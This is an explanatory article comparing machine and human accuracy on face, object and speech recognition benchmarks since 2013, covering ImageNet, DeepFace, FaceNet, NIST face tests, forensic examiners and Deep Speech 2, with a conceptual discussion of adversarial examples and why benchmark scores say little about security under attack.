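# Human-level accuracy in face, object and speech recognition since 2013, and what it implies for security

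## The 2013 claim, the tasks and how they are scored

Recognition systems are computer programs that identify the faces, objects or spoken words in a photograph or sound recording. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with known answers. On some benchmarks they have also tested people, whose score is called the human baseline. Around 2013, programs built on deep neural networks began to reach that baseline on several visual tasks. Recognition systems now control access to phones, border gates and telephone banking, where some users have a reason to cheat, so it matters whether human-level accuracy on a benchmark gives any protection against them.

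### The claim and its caveats

Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI, gave a much-repeated wording of the claim in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), a guest lecture at Berkeley. He said that since 2013 deep networks had matched human performance at recognising objects and faces, solving CAPTCHAs (the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep programs out) and reading addresses, "and other tasks". He showed the same slide in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017).

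The list does not include speech. The organisers of *Deep Learning Summer School, Montreal 2015* (2015), where Goodfellow also lectured, wrote on VideoLectures that deep learning had dramatically improved speech recognition, among other fields, but they made no comparison with people. The claim of human-level accuracy on telephone speech dates from 2016 and rests on separate evidence.

The year 2013 is only approximate, even for object recognition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported what its authors believed to be the first published score better than a person's on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

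In the full written version of his lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) dates the change to "about 2013" but cautions that the benchmarks are not particularly well suited to comparing machines with humans. One problem is that people do badly on parts of them, which lowers the human baseline. For example, ImageNet has a category for the dhole, an Asian wild dog that few people could name.

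Goodfellow also cautions that the test pictures tend to show their subjects clearly and in typical settings. He used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family were not certain what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was apple. One photograph is little evidence of how often such failures occur, but it shows that a program can match people on a benchmark and still do worse than they do on an ordinary phone picture.

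Others dropped the hedges when they repeated the claim. A Georgia Tech course, *Adversarial Training* (2019), reused the slide. Chadha (2020) went further in *What are adversarial examples?*, notes for a Stanford course, writing that websites were looking for a replacement for CAPTCHAs because programs solved them more accurately than humans. Goodfellow's own claim in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general audience, was narrower, saying that object recognition had reached human performance "as measured by some test set benchmarks".

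### Deep networks, gradients and embeddings

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A deep network has many layers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the size of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition as 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights.

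Textbooks often show a network's layers as increasingly abstract, representing edges first, then corners and contours, then whole objects. In *Ian Goodfellow*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow said researchers saw layers this way when deep learning took off in 2006. He thought most of them had since come to see a network more as a computer program. Some networks update a single representation several times.

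Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and a large set of labelled examples. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss, J, turns its answers into one number that is large when the answers are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

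new w = old w − η × (∂J/∂w)

Here η is the step size. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. The program repeats this update many thousands of times, and the loss falls. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels, with the weights fixed, to find which changes to an image would raise the loss.

Face and voice recognition systems often use an embedding, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for a given input. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The system then compares two faces by measuring the distance between their lists. It doesn't need a category for each person, so it can compare people who weren't in its training data.

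### What each task asks, and what its score counts

**Objects.** In object classification, a program names the main object in an image. In object detection, it must name every object in the target categories and draw a box around each one. The comparisons between programs and humans on ImageNet use the classification task.

The usual ImageNet score is the top-5 error. The program offers five labels for each picture, and the answer counts as correct if the official label is among them. If the picture shows a dhole and the program offers red fox, dingo, coyote, dhole and grey wolf, in that order, its first guess is wrong but its answer still counts as correct. If the first guess is right for 780 pictures in 1,000 and the five guesses include the right label for 940, the top-1 error is 22% and the top-5 error is 6%. The rule allows five guesses because each picture has only one official label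 but may well show several things.

Detection is scored by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real objects that the program found, and precision is the share of its boxes that were right. If there are ten cars and the program draws eight boxes, six of them right, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A box normally counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. Russakovsky and colleagues loosened this threshold for small objects. They point out that a box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 scores an overlap of only 0.25, although it is off by no more than a human annotator typically is.

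Face detection locates faces in an image. Face verification decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Face identification searches a gallery of known people for the person in an image. The risks of identification differ greatly from those of verification, as the arithmetic below shows.

A verification system computes the distance between two embeddings and accepts the pair if the distance is below a threshold set by the operator. It can wrongly accept images of two different people (a false match) or wrongly reject two images of the same person (a false non-match). If, at a given threshold, it rejects 30 of 1,000 same-person pairs and accepts one of 1,000 different-person pairs, its false non-match rate is 3% and its false match rate is 0.1%. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but rejects more legitimate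 users.

Overall accuracy in this example is 98.45%. A second system that rejects one same-person pair and accepts 30 different-person pairs has the same accuracy but lets in thirty times as many strangers. A comparison with people that reports only accuracy would not show this difference.

If the first system searches a gallery of 1,000 people for someone who is not in it, it makes 1,000 comparisons, each with a 0.1% chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Unlocking a phone would take only one comparison, so the chance of a false match would stay at 0.1%.

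**Speech.** Speech recognition identifies what someone said, while speaker recognition identifies who said it. Speaker recognition errors are false matches and false non-matches, as with faces. Accuracy on one task is little evidence of accuracy on the other, since even a perfect transcript is no evidence that the voice belongs to the account holder.

The standard score for transcripts is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says "please send the signed contract to my office by Friday", which is ten words, and the program writes "please send a signed contract to office by next Friday". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "my" and inserted "next", so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The formula weights every word equally, so a program that drops only the word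 "not" from a ten-word instruction has an error rate of 10%, even though it has reversed the meaning.

**CAPTCHAs.** A CAPTCHA shows an image meant to be easy for people to read and hard for programs. The natural score is the share of whole puzzles solved, since one wrong character fails the puzzle. A program that reads single characters with 98% accuracy solves about 85% of eight-character puzzles (0.98⁸), if its errors are independent. Reading addresses is similar, because one wrong digit makes a house number useless.

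### The i.i.d. assumption, and how an attacker breaks it

Scores for object, face and speech recognition normally come from test inputs that nobody picked to cause errors, unlike CAPTCHAs, which websites deliberately make hard for programs. How well any of these scores predicts later performance depends on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which is that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same source. Where this holds, a benchmark score is an excellent forecast. A classifier that errs on 2% of 10,000 test images will err on very nearly 2% of further images from that source, because chance in the choice of test images typically shifts the measured rate by only about 0.14 percentage points either way.

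The assumption can't be relied on in security, because an attacker supplies some of the inputs. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) treats its two halves separately, and an attacker can violate either.

The attacker breaks the "identical" half by sending inputs of a kind that the benchmark hardly contains. Goodfellow calls an input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to make a model err. The term first described images with changes too small for people to notice, after a discovery in 2013, but he no longer requires the change to be small. He counts his own apple in the mesh bag because he looked for a setting that would defeat the model. An input designed this way counts even if the model classifies it correctly, so researchers can speak of an error rate on adversarial examples.

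Most experiments use a restricted version. The researcher takes an ordinary test image x with correct label y and searches for a change η, of at most ε per pixel, that makes the loss J(x + η, y) as large as possible. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. Goodfellow notes that this measure is only half adversarial because the starting images are still drawn at random. A real attacker may also choose the starting image.

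An attacker can break the "independent" half without any skill in image manipulation, by sending ordinary inputs until one fails and then resending that one. With an error rate r, the first failure takes 1/r tries on average. Goodfellow works this through for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures with 10,000 test images. A model that scores 98% on the benchmark has r = 0.02, so the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can repeat it in the remaining 9,950 submissions. Counting the first failure, the model gets 9,951 of 10,000 wrong, or 99.51%.

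Better accuracy delays this attack but doesn't stop it. To keep errors under attack to 5% of the same 10,000 tries, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks this is well below the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. His calculation assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the attacker can see the results and is never locked out.

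Those conditions vary with the setting. At a guarded door, an impostor who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another risks arrest, so a low error rate deters him. If he can buy the same face recognition product and test it at home, most of that deterrent disappears. The system must also mistake him for someone on the access list, because failing to recognise him does not open the door. Getting a fake picture past a detector is easier, because many different pictures would work and anonymous accounts let someone fail repeatedly with little consequence.

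In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited knowledge of the model or none. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. Some let the attacker send trial inputs and see the model's probabilities, while others allow neither. Slides by Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology place a "gray-box" class between the two. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because inputs that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can practise on a substitute.

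It also matters who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender then usually wins. His example is the text CAPTCHA, where the website is the attacker because it tries to fool the network. Its puzzles are public, so whoever builds the network can take their time training on them. A face recognition system at a gate is in the opposite position, because its weights stay fixed while attackers adapt to them. Success on CAPTCHAs therefore shows that a network can read deliberately difficult images when the attacker moves first, which is the order that favours the network.

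Two systems with the same benchmark score may differ in how hard their mistakes are to find, how reliably those mistakes repeat and how useful they are to an attacker. None of the scores defined above measures these differences. We therefore need evidence on how well a benchmark score predicts a system's errors when an attacker chooses the inputs, and on whether the changes that brought machines up to the human baseline also made their mistakes harder for an attacker to find.

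## How machines compare with people on faces and objects

The best-known evidence that machines match people at recognising faces comes from DeepFace, a face verification system that researchers at Facebook and Tel Aviv University described in 2014. It scored 97.35% on a benchmark where people had scored 97.53%. The strength of this evidence depends on how the system reached its score, which people took the test and what they could see.

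### How DeepFace works

Taigman, Yang and colleagues, in *DeepFace*, divide the task into four steps: detect, align, represent and classify.

Detection finds the face and crops the photograph around it. A small program then marks six points around the eyes, nose and mouth.

Alignment turns every face to look straight ahead. The system first rotates, scales and shifts the crop until the six points sit in standard positions. That can't correct a head turned to one side, so the system marks another 67 points. It matches these to the same points on a generic 3D face, made by averaging 3D scans, to estimate the camera's angle. It then divides the face into triangles between the points and stretches each triangle into its place in a frontal view.

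The representation step feeds the aligned face into a nine-layer network as a colour image of 152 by 152 pixels. The early layers apply the same small filters across the whole image and pick up edges and texture. The next three layers learn a different filter for each location. This suits aligned faces because the eyebrows are always in roughly the same place and look very different from the chin, but it would make little sense for ordinary photographs. The separate filters also make the network very large, with more than 120 million parameters, over 95% of them in these three layers and the two that follow.

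The network learns by classifying training photographs. For each one, it assigns a probability to each of 4,030 people, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right person. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. To compare people outside the training set, the researchers drop the last layer and use the output of the layer before it as the embedding. In the simplest version, the system multiplies the embeddings of two faces number by number and adds up the products. A high total indicates the same person.

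The training set held 4.4 million photographs from Facebook, with 800 to 1,200 of each person. The researchers kept back the most recent 5% of each person's photographs for testing, so the network had to recognise people who had aged a little. It named the wrong person for 8.7% of these test photographs. Training it on fewer photographs of the same people raised the error to 10.9% with half the set, 15.1% with a fifth and 20.7% with a tenth. The researchers blamed overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training photographs and does worse on new ones. Because the error was still falling at 4.4 million photographs, they expected that more would lower it further.

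DeepFace came close to human accuracy on a different collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which consists of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, most of them celebrities. The test is to decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows one person or two. A single DeepFace network scored 95.92% without any training on this collection. Tuning the comparison of embeddings on labelled pairs from the benchmark raised the score to 97.00%. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, scored 97.35%. One of its networks had additional training on photographs of another 100,000 people.

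Alignment raised these scores a great deal. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the flat rotation and scaling, and 87.9% with no alignment. Picture quality mattered too. Professional photographers took most of the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild. On a similar benchmark made from YouTube videos, which are often blurred, a single DeepFace network scored 91.4%, or 92.5% after corrections to the labels.

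### How people scored on the same photographs

The figure for human accuracy comes from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009), published five years before DeepFace. The researchers showed the 6,000 pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten workers judged each pair and stated how confident they were, and the researchers averaged their replies.

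The researchers ran three versions of the test. Workers who saw the original photographs scored 99.20%. When the researchers blacked out everything except the face and a little of its surroundings, the score fell to 97.53%, tripling the error rate. When they hid the face and showed only the rest of the picture, workers still scored 94.27%, because clothing, hair, or the backdrop of a press conference often revealed the answer. DeepFace had the same accuracy when it used only 2D alignment.

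Taigman and colleagues compared DeepFace with the 97.53% scored by people who saw little more than the face. The choice is reasonable, since their network also received little more than the face. But people scored higher when they saw the whole photograph, as they normally would.

On 6,000 pairs, DeepFace's 97.35% means about 159 mistakes and the workers' 97.53% about 148. Taigman and colleagues give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points for DeepFace's score, or 15 pairs, so chance in the choice of pairs could easily account for the difference of 11. DeepFace and the workers were level on cropped photographs. On the original photographs, the workers made only about 48 mistakes, less than a third as many as DeepFace.

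The 97.53% score averages ten workers' judgements of each pair, so a typical worker alone would probably do worse. If two of the ten misjudge a pair, the other eight can outweigh them. Workers may also have recognised some of the celebrities. People are much better at matching faces they know than faces of strangers, and a border guard or bank clerk deals mostly with strangers.

Kumar and colleagues took their procedure from a 2007 study in which O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues reported that algorithms "surpass humans matching faces over changes in illumination". Machines had therefore beaten people on some sets of face photographs before deep networks became the dominant method. The new result concerned pictures from the web, with varied poses, lighting and expressions.

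### FaceNet and the end of the benchmark's usefulness

Within months, programs exceeded human accuracy on cropped faces. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014) reported 98.52% accuracy with a statistical method that was not a deep network. A year later, a system from Google also exceeded the accuracy of the workers who had seen the whole photograph.

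Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to produce good embeddings directly, without first teaching it to name people. Each training example consists of three photographs: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. With d for the distance between two embeddings, the training pushes the network towards

d(a, p)² + 0.2 < d(a, n)²

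Each face becomes a list of only 128 numbers. The squared distance between the two photographs of one person must be at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance between the anchor, which is one of those two photographs, and the stranger. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the gap is too small and the loss is 0.1. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is zero and the example changes nothing.

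FaceNet learned from between 100 and 200 million photographs of about eight million people. It judged 99.63% of pairs correctly, making about 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, compared with 48 for the workers on uncropped photographs. The researchers found that five of the 13 pairs labelled as the same person that FaceNet had rejected actually showed two different people.

With so few mistakes left, some of them due to wrong labels, the benchmark could no longer separate good systems from better ones. Its small size mattered more for security. Only half of its pairs, 3,000, show two different people and so could produce a false match. That is too few to distinguish a system that accepts one stranger in 10,000 from one that accepts one in a million.

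Accuracy on such a test is also a poor guide to how well a system searches a gallery. If DeepFace was wrong equally often on pairs of the same person and pairs of different people, it judged 2.65% of the different-person pairs to be the same person. At that rate, a search through 12 million people would return about 318,000 false matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, call Labeled Faces in the Wild an easy task because researchers score it at very high false match rates.

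Stricter conditions produced much lower scores. According to NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, the winner of a 2017 verification contest rejected 22% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. In 2015, FaceNet had misjudged fewer than 0.4% of pairs in the older benchmark.

### Searches through 12 million faces

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the largest independent tests of face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. For NIST's 2018 report, Grother and colleagues tested 127 algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people.

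They score identification in two ways, for two uses. A detective with one photograph of a suspect can look through a list of candidates, so the program returns the most similar faces in order, and a miss means that the right person is too far down the list. A driving-licence office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities can't review a list for each one, so it sets a threshold, and the program reports only faces that score above it. A miss then includes every case in which the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold.

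Grother and colleagues exactly repeated a 2013 test, using the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The table gives the miss rate of each year's most accurate algorithm.

| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person is not the first candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person scores below a threshold that gives false alarms in one search per 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

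Progress had been much slower before that. Between 2010 and 2013 the leading developer cut its misses by about 30%, and the others by about 10%. Grother and colleagues attribute the later gains to deep networks replacing older methods. By 2018 at least 28 developers had an algorithm better than the best of 2013, though the worst entries still missed more than half of the people they should have found.

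With 12 million people in the gallery and one recent photograph of each, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With all available photographs of each person, the failure rate was 0.19%. But at the strict threshold, which allows a false alarm in only one search per 1,000, the best algorithm missed the right person in 10.7% of searches. The miss rate is so much higher because the threshold has to exclude millions of strangers. A program that makes 12 million comparisons per search can make only about one false match per 12 billion comparisons to stay within that limit, if the comparisons are independent. Many true matches score too low to pass, usually because the photograph is poor, the person has aged, or someone else in the gallery looks similar.

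NIST (2019) attributed the best algorithms' remaining errors to ageing, injury and poor images, and estimated that at least 5% of images gave scores weak enough to need human review. NIST (2020) cautioned that such low error rates depend on how police take mugshots, with a cooperative subject and an attendant present. None of these figures applies to someone who wants to avoid recognition, because that person would not cooperate in this way.

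Scores have continued to improve. In February 2023 the best algorithms matched 99.88% of searches in the 12-million test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In April 2025 the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate on NIST's leaderboard for that gallery, 0.07% (seven misses in 10,000 searches), according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor, announced that it had taken first place on the same gallery, but this is the company's own account of NIST's results.

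The recent figures exaggerate the progress since 2018. A miss rate depends on the threshold used, so 0.07% can't be compared with 0.45% or 10.7% without knowing the threshold for each. The test also became easier. NIST (2021) removed faulty photographs, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, which lowered the miss rate of every algorithm.

Face recognition algorithms may have little room left to improve on some photographs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a software vendor's talk at a NIST conference, compared the ten best recent algorithms for one-to-one verification with the ten best that were more than three years old. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, while errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. Algorithms ranked well below the leaders now also perform well. In NIST's March 2026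 verification test of more than 350 algorithms, the one ranked 112th rejected only 1.08% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

These results don't show that machines match people, because Grother and colleagues did not measure human accuracy. Measuring it on the large gallery would be nearly impossible, since at ten seconds per comparison, one person would need 3.8 years without sleep to search 12 million faces once. Machines passed people at this task long ago on speed alone. Whether a machine or a person is better at judging the same two photographs remains an open question.

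### Algorithms against forensic examiners

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested people who compare faces for a living on 20 pairs of photographs chosen because they were hard to judge. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed the same person to certain that it showed two different people.

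The 184 participants belonged to five groups. Forensic facial examiners compare faces in detail and may testify in court, while facial reviewers make quicker comparisons, for example to produce investigative leads. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural talent for faces and usually no training. Fingerprint examiners served as a control group because they are trained in forensic comparison, but not of faces. The fifth group, students, had 30 seconds for each pair. Everyone else had three months for the whole test and could use their own tools.

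The researchers tested four deep networks from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs. They scored people and networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures for people are medians.

| Who judged the pairs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Second algorithm of 2017 | 0.96 |
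| Forensic facial examiners (57) | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers (30) | 0.87 |
| First algorithm of 2017 | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers (13) | 0.83 |
| Algorithm of 2016 | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners (53) | 0.76 |
| Algorithm of 2015 | 0.68 |
| Students (31) | 0.68 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of students who had little time to slightly above that of the median examiner. The best algorithm's lead over the median examiner is uncertain. The 20 pairs allow at most 100 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair, so a lead of 0.03 amounts to about three comparisons. Scores within each group also varied widely, and some examiners did better than the best algorithm. The large gap between examiners and students is more certain, although the examiners' extra time must account for part of it.

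This test is a much better basis for a claim of parity than Labeled Faces in the Wild, because the people were experts with good reason to do well and they judged pairs that the researchers had selected for difficulty. The 2016 algorithm was better than the typical student but much worse than the typical examiner, so whether it had "human-level" accuracy depended on which people it was compared with.

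The researchers also combined judgments by putting ratings on a common scale and averaging them. Two examiners were more accurate than one, which supports the suspicion that averaging ten workers raised the human baseline on the older benchmark. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate still, with a median AUC of 1.0. Averaging helps when two judges make mistakes on different pairs, because the one who is right can correct the other. This suggests that the best algorithm and the typical examiner made mistakes on different faces, even though their scores were similar.

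### Objects: five years of ImageNet

For objects, the widely quoted human error rate of 5.1% comes from one well-practised person. Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the ImageNet competition, built a web page that showed a test photograph beside all 1,000 categories, with example pictures of each, and asked people to choose up to five labels. Two annotators labelled enough photographs to be scored. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%.

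Machines approached that score quickly. The table lists leading entries on the same benchmark.

| Year | Network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

AlexNet, which persuaded most of the field to adopt deep learning, won in 2012 against a runner-up with an error of 26.2%. GoogLeNet, which Goodfellow cites for his claim about objects, had not reached the human baseline. Its error was 6.8% on the 1,500 photographs that the practised annotator labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that a gap this large in the annotator's favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. They concluded that a person with enough training still outperformed GoogLeNet.

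Goodfellow's date of 2013 does fit the result of the other annotator, who had practised on only 100 photographs. That annotator's error was 12.0%, close to the 11.7% of the winning network in 2013. Someone with no practice would presumably have done worse, so machines probably passed ordinary people on this benchmark in 2013 or earlier.

The February 2015 network beat the practised annotator by only 0.16 percentage points. With 1,500 photographs, the human figure could vary by chance by about 0.6 points in either direction, so that result was a tie. ResNet's lead of 1.5 points is too large for that variation to explain.

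But the annotator did worse partly because they had to remember a list of 1,000 category names. Of the 76 errors, 28 were confusions between closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 18 occurred because the annotator had not noticed that the right category existed. Without those 18, the human error would be 3.9%, and ResNet's lead would again be small enough to be due to chance.

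GoogLeNet rarely confused related breeds. It had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs whose colours a filter had altered, which hardly affected the annotator. The two therefore had similar error rates but very different weaknesses. This is useful to someone who wants to fool a network, because changing a picture's colours is easy and a person would still recognise the object.

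A better-organised human team would also have made fewer errors. Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but five. That is an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The human figure is generous because it assumes that the pair would always know which of them was right. Later researchers relabelled ImageNet photographs and tested people and machines again on new ones, and their results changed the comparison.

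### Finding every object or face in a picture

There is no comparable claim that machines match people at detection. The standard benchmark for objects is COCO, which shows everyday scenes with 80 categories of object. The standard benchmark for faces is WIDER FACE, which has 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 faces, many tiny or partly hidden.

Both use average precision, which combines precision and recall in one number. The program gives each box a confidence score, and the scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident. Each time a box correctly finds a new object, the scorer records the precision so far. The average precision is the mean of these values over all the objects, with zero for any object the program never finds. Suppose there are four cars, and the program draws five boxes that are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision is 1 at the first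 car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%.

A program can raise this score by finding more objects or by assigning lower confidence to its wrong boxes. If the wrong box in third place had been ranked last, the score would have been 75%.

An ensemble built on ResNet won the 2015 COCO detection competition with an average precision of about 37%. *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (Zong, Song and Liu, 2023) reported 66.0% on COCO. *TinaFace* (Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported 92.4% on the hardest part of WIDER FACE.

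WIDER FACE and COCO score detections differently, so these numbers don't show that finding faces is nearly solved and finding objects is not. WIDER FACE uses the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the highest of which are very strict. For an object 100 pixels wide and high, a box that is perfect on three sides and six pixels short on the fourth has an overlap of 0.94, which fails the last threshold.

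A person drawing boxes with a mouse would often fail it too, which is one reason neither benchmark has a sound human baseline. Another is that the correct answers are boxes drawn by people, so a human score would mainly measure how closely two people agree about where an object ends. People also don't naturally attach a confidence score to each box, although Kumar and colleagues showed with faces that researchers can ask for one. When Lin and colleagues (2014) introduced COCO, they compared paid annotators with experts only on whether a category appeared in a picture, not on the boxes. Researchers can therefore use an average precision of 66% or 92% to compare programs with each other, but not with people.

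### Which people, and when

Goodfellow's "since 2013" is roughly right for objects if machines are compared with a person who has had little practice with the 1,000 categories. Machines matched a practiced person in early 2015 and surpassed that person at the end of the year, though much of their lead came from categories that the person had confused or overlooked. The date is slightly early for faces. DeepFace matched the averaged answers of groups of untrained workers in 2014 when the workers saw only the face, and FaceNet surpassed those of groups who saw the whole photograph in 2015. The strongest result came in 2017, when an algorithm matched the typical forensic examiner, though on only 20 pairs of faces.

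The people in these tests differed in their training, how much time they had and what they could see, but nobody had altered a photograph or disguised a face to mislead them or the machines.

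## How machines compare with people on speech

In October 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. On the better-known of two test sets, it made about 20 fewer errors than the transcribers in 21,000 words. Within five months, IBM had tested other transcribers on the same recordings, found that they made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers, and denied that machines had caught up. The two companies disagreed mainly about how much effort the human transcribers should put in.

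### From sound to words

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that followed the standard design of the time. Every 10 milliseconds, the system takes a 25-millisecond slice of the recording, called a frame, and measures the frame's energy in each of 40 frequency bands. A neural network called the acoustic model uses these measurements to give a probability to each of about 9,000 sound units. A unit is part of a vowel or consonant, such as the start of a "t" that follows an "e". A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each of 30,500 words.

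Many words sound alike, so the system also has a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is. The simplest version predicts each word from the three before it. The recogniser looks for the words w that maximise

P(sound | w) × P(w)

Suppose someone mumbles the third word of "she lives in Boston", and the sound fits "and" twice as well as "in". If the language model gives "in" 50 times the probability of "and" in that position, the combined odds favor "in" by 25 to 1.

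The system first makes a quick pass with a small language model to produce up to 500 candidate transcripts of each utterance, then ranks them again with larger models. Some of these are neural networks that use all the earlier words in the utterance, and others process it backwards. With one of Microsoft's acoustic models, adding the neural language models cut the word error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Always choosing the most accurate candidate would have cut it to 2.7%, so more than half of the remaining errors came from poor ranking.

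Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) replaced most of these parts with a single network in *Deep Speech 2*. Their system, built at the Chinese internet company Baidu, turns sound directly into letters and needs no pronunciation dictionary. At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter. The program merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "cc–aa–t", where each dash is a blank, becomes "cat".

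The training transcripts don't record when each letter begins. The loss therefore adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text:

J = −log Σ p(ℓ₁) × p(ℓ₂) × … × p(ℓ_T)

Here ℓ₁ to ℓ_T are the symbols at the T time steps, and the sum covers every sequence that gives the right text. For example, over two time steps, the sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all reduce to the one-letter word "a". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3 at both steps, the total is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72, and the loss is about 0.33.

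Deep Speech 2 still used a separate language model to choose between transcripts. It picked the transcript y with the highest value of

log p_network(y | sound) + α log p_language(y) + β × (number of words in y)

The weight α sets the language model's influence. Each extra word multiplies in another probability below one, so without the last term the score would favour short transcripts. On a development set of mostly read speech, the language model cut one network's error from 14.9% to 9.5%.

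Later networks learned to do more of what the language model had done. In an attention-based network, one part encodes the sound as lists of numbers, and a second part writes the transcript piece by piece. For each piece, the second part calculates how much weight to give each stretch of the recording, and it also uses the text it has already written. *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model for state-of-the-art results on Switchboard* (2020) reported that a network of this kind, with no pronunciation dictionary, beat the best systems of the older design.

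### Deep Speech 2 against paid workers

Amodei and colleagues compared their system with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers transcribed each clip, typically about five seconds long, and could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers scored only the better of the two transcripts, so the human baseline is better than a typical worker's score, though the workers were not professional transcribers.

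| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1992 set | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1993 set | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Audiobooks, clean set | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Audiobooks, other set | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| European accents, non-native | 17.6% | 12.8% |
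| Indian accents | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Newspaper sentences read in quiet | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| The same, read in buses, cafés and streets | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| The same, with noise added by computer | 45.1% | 31.3% |

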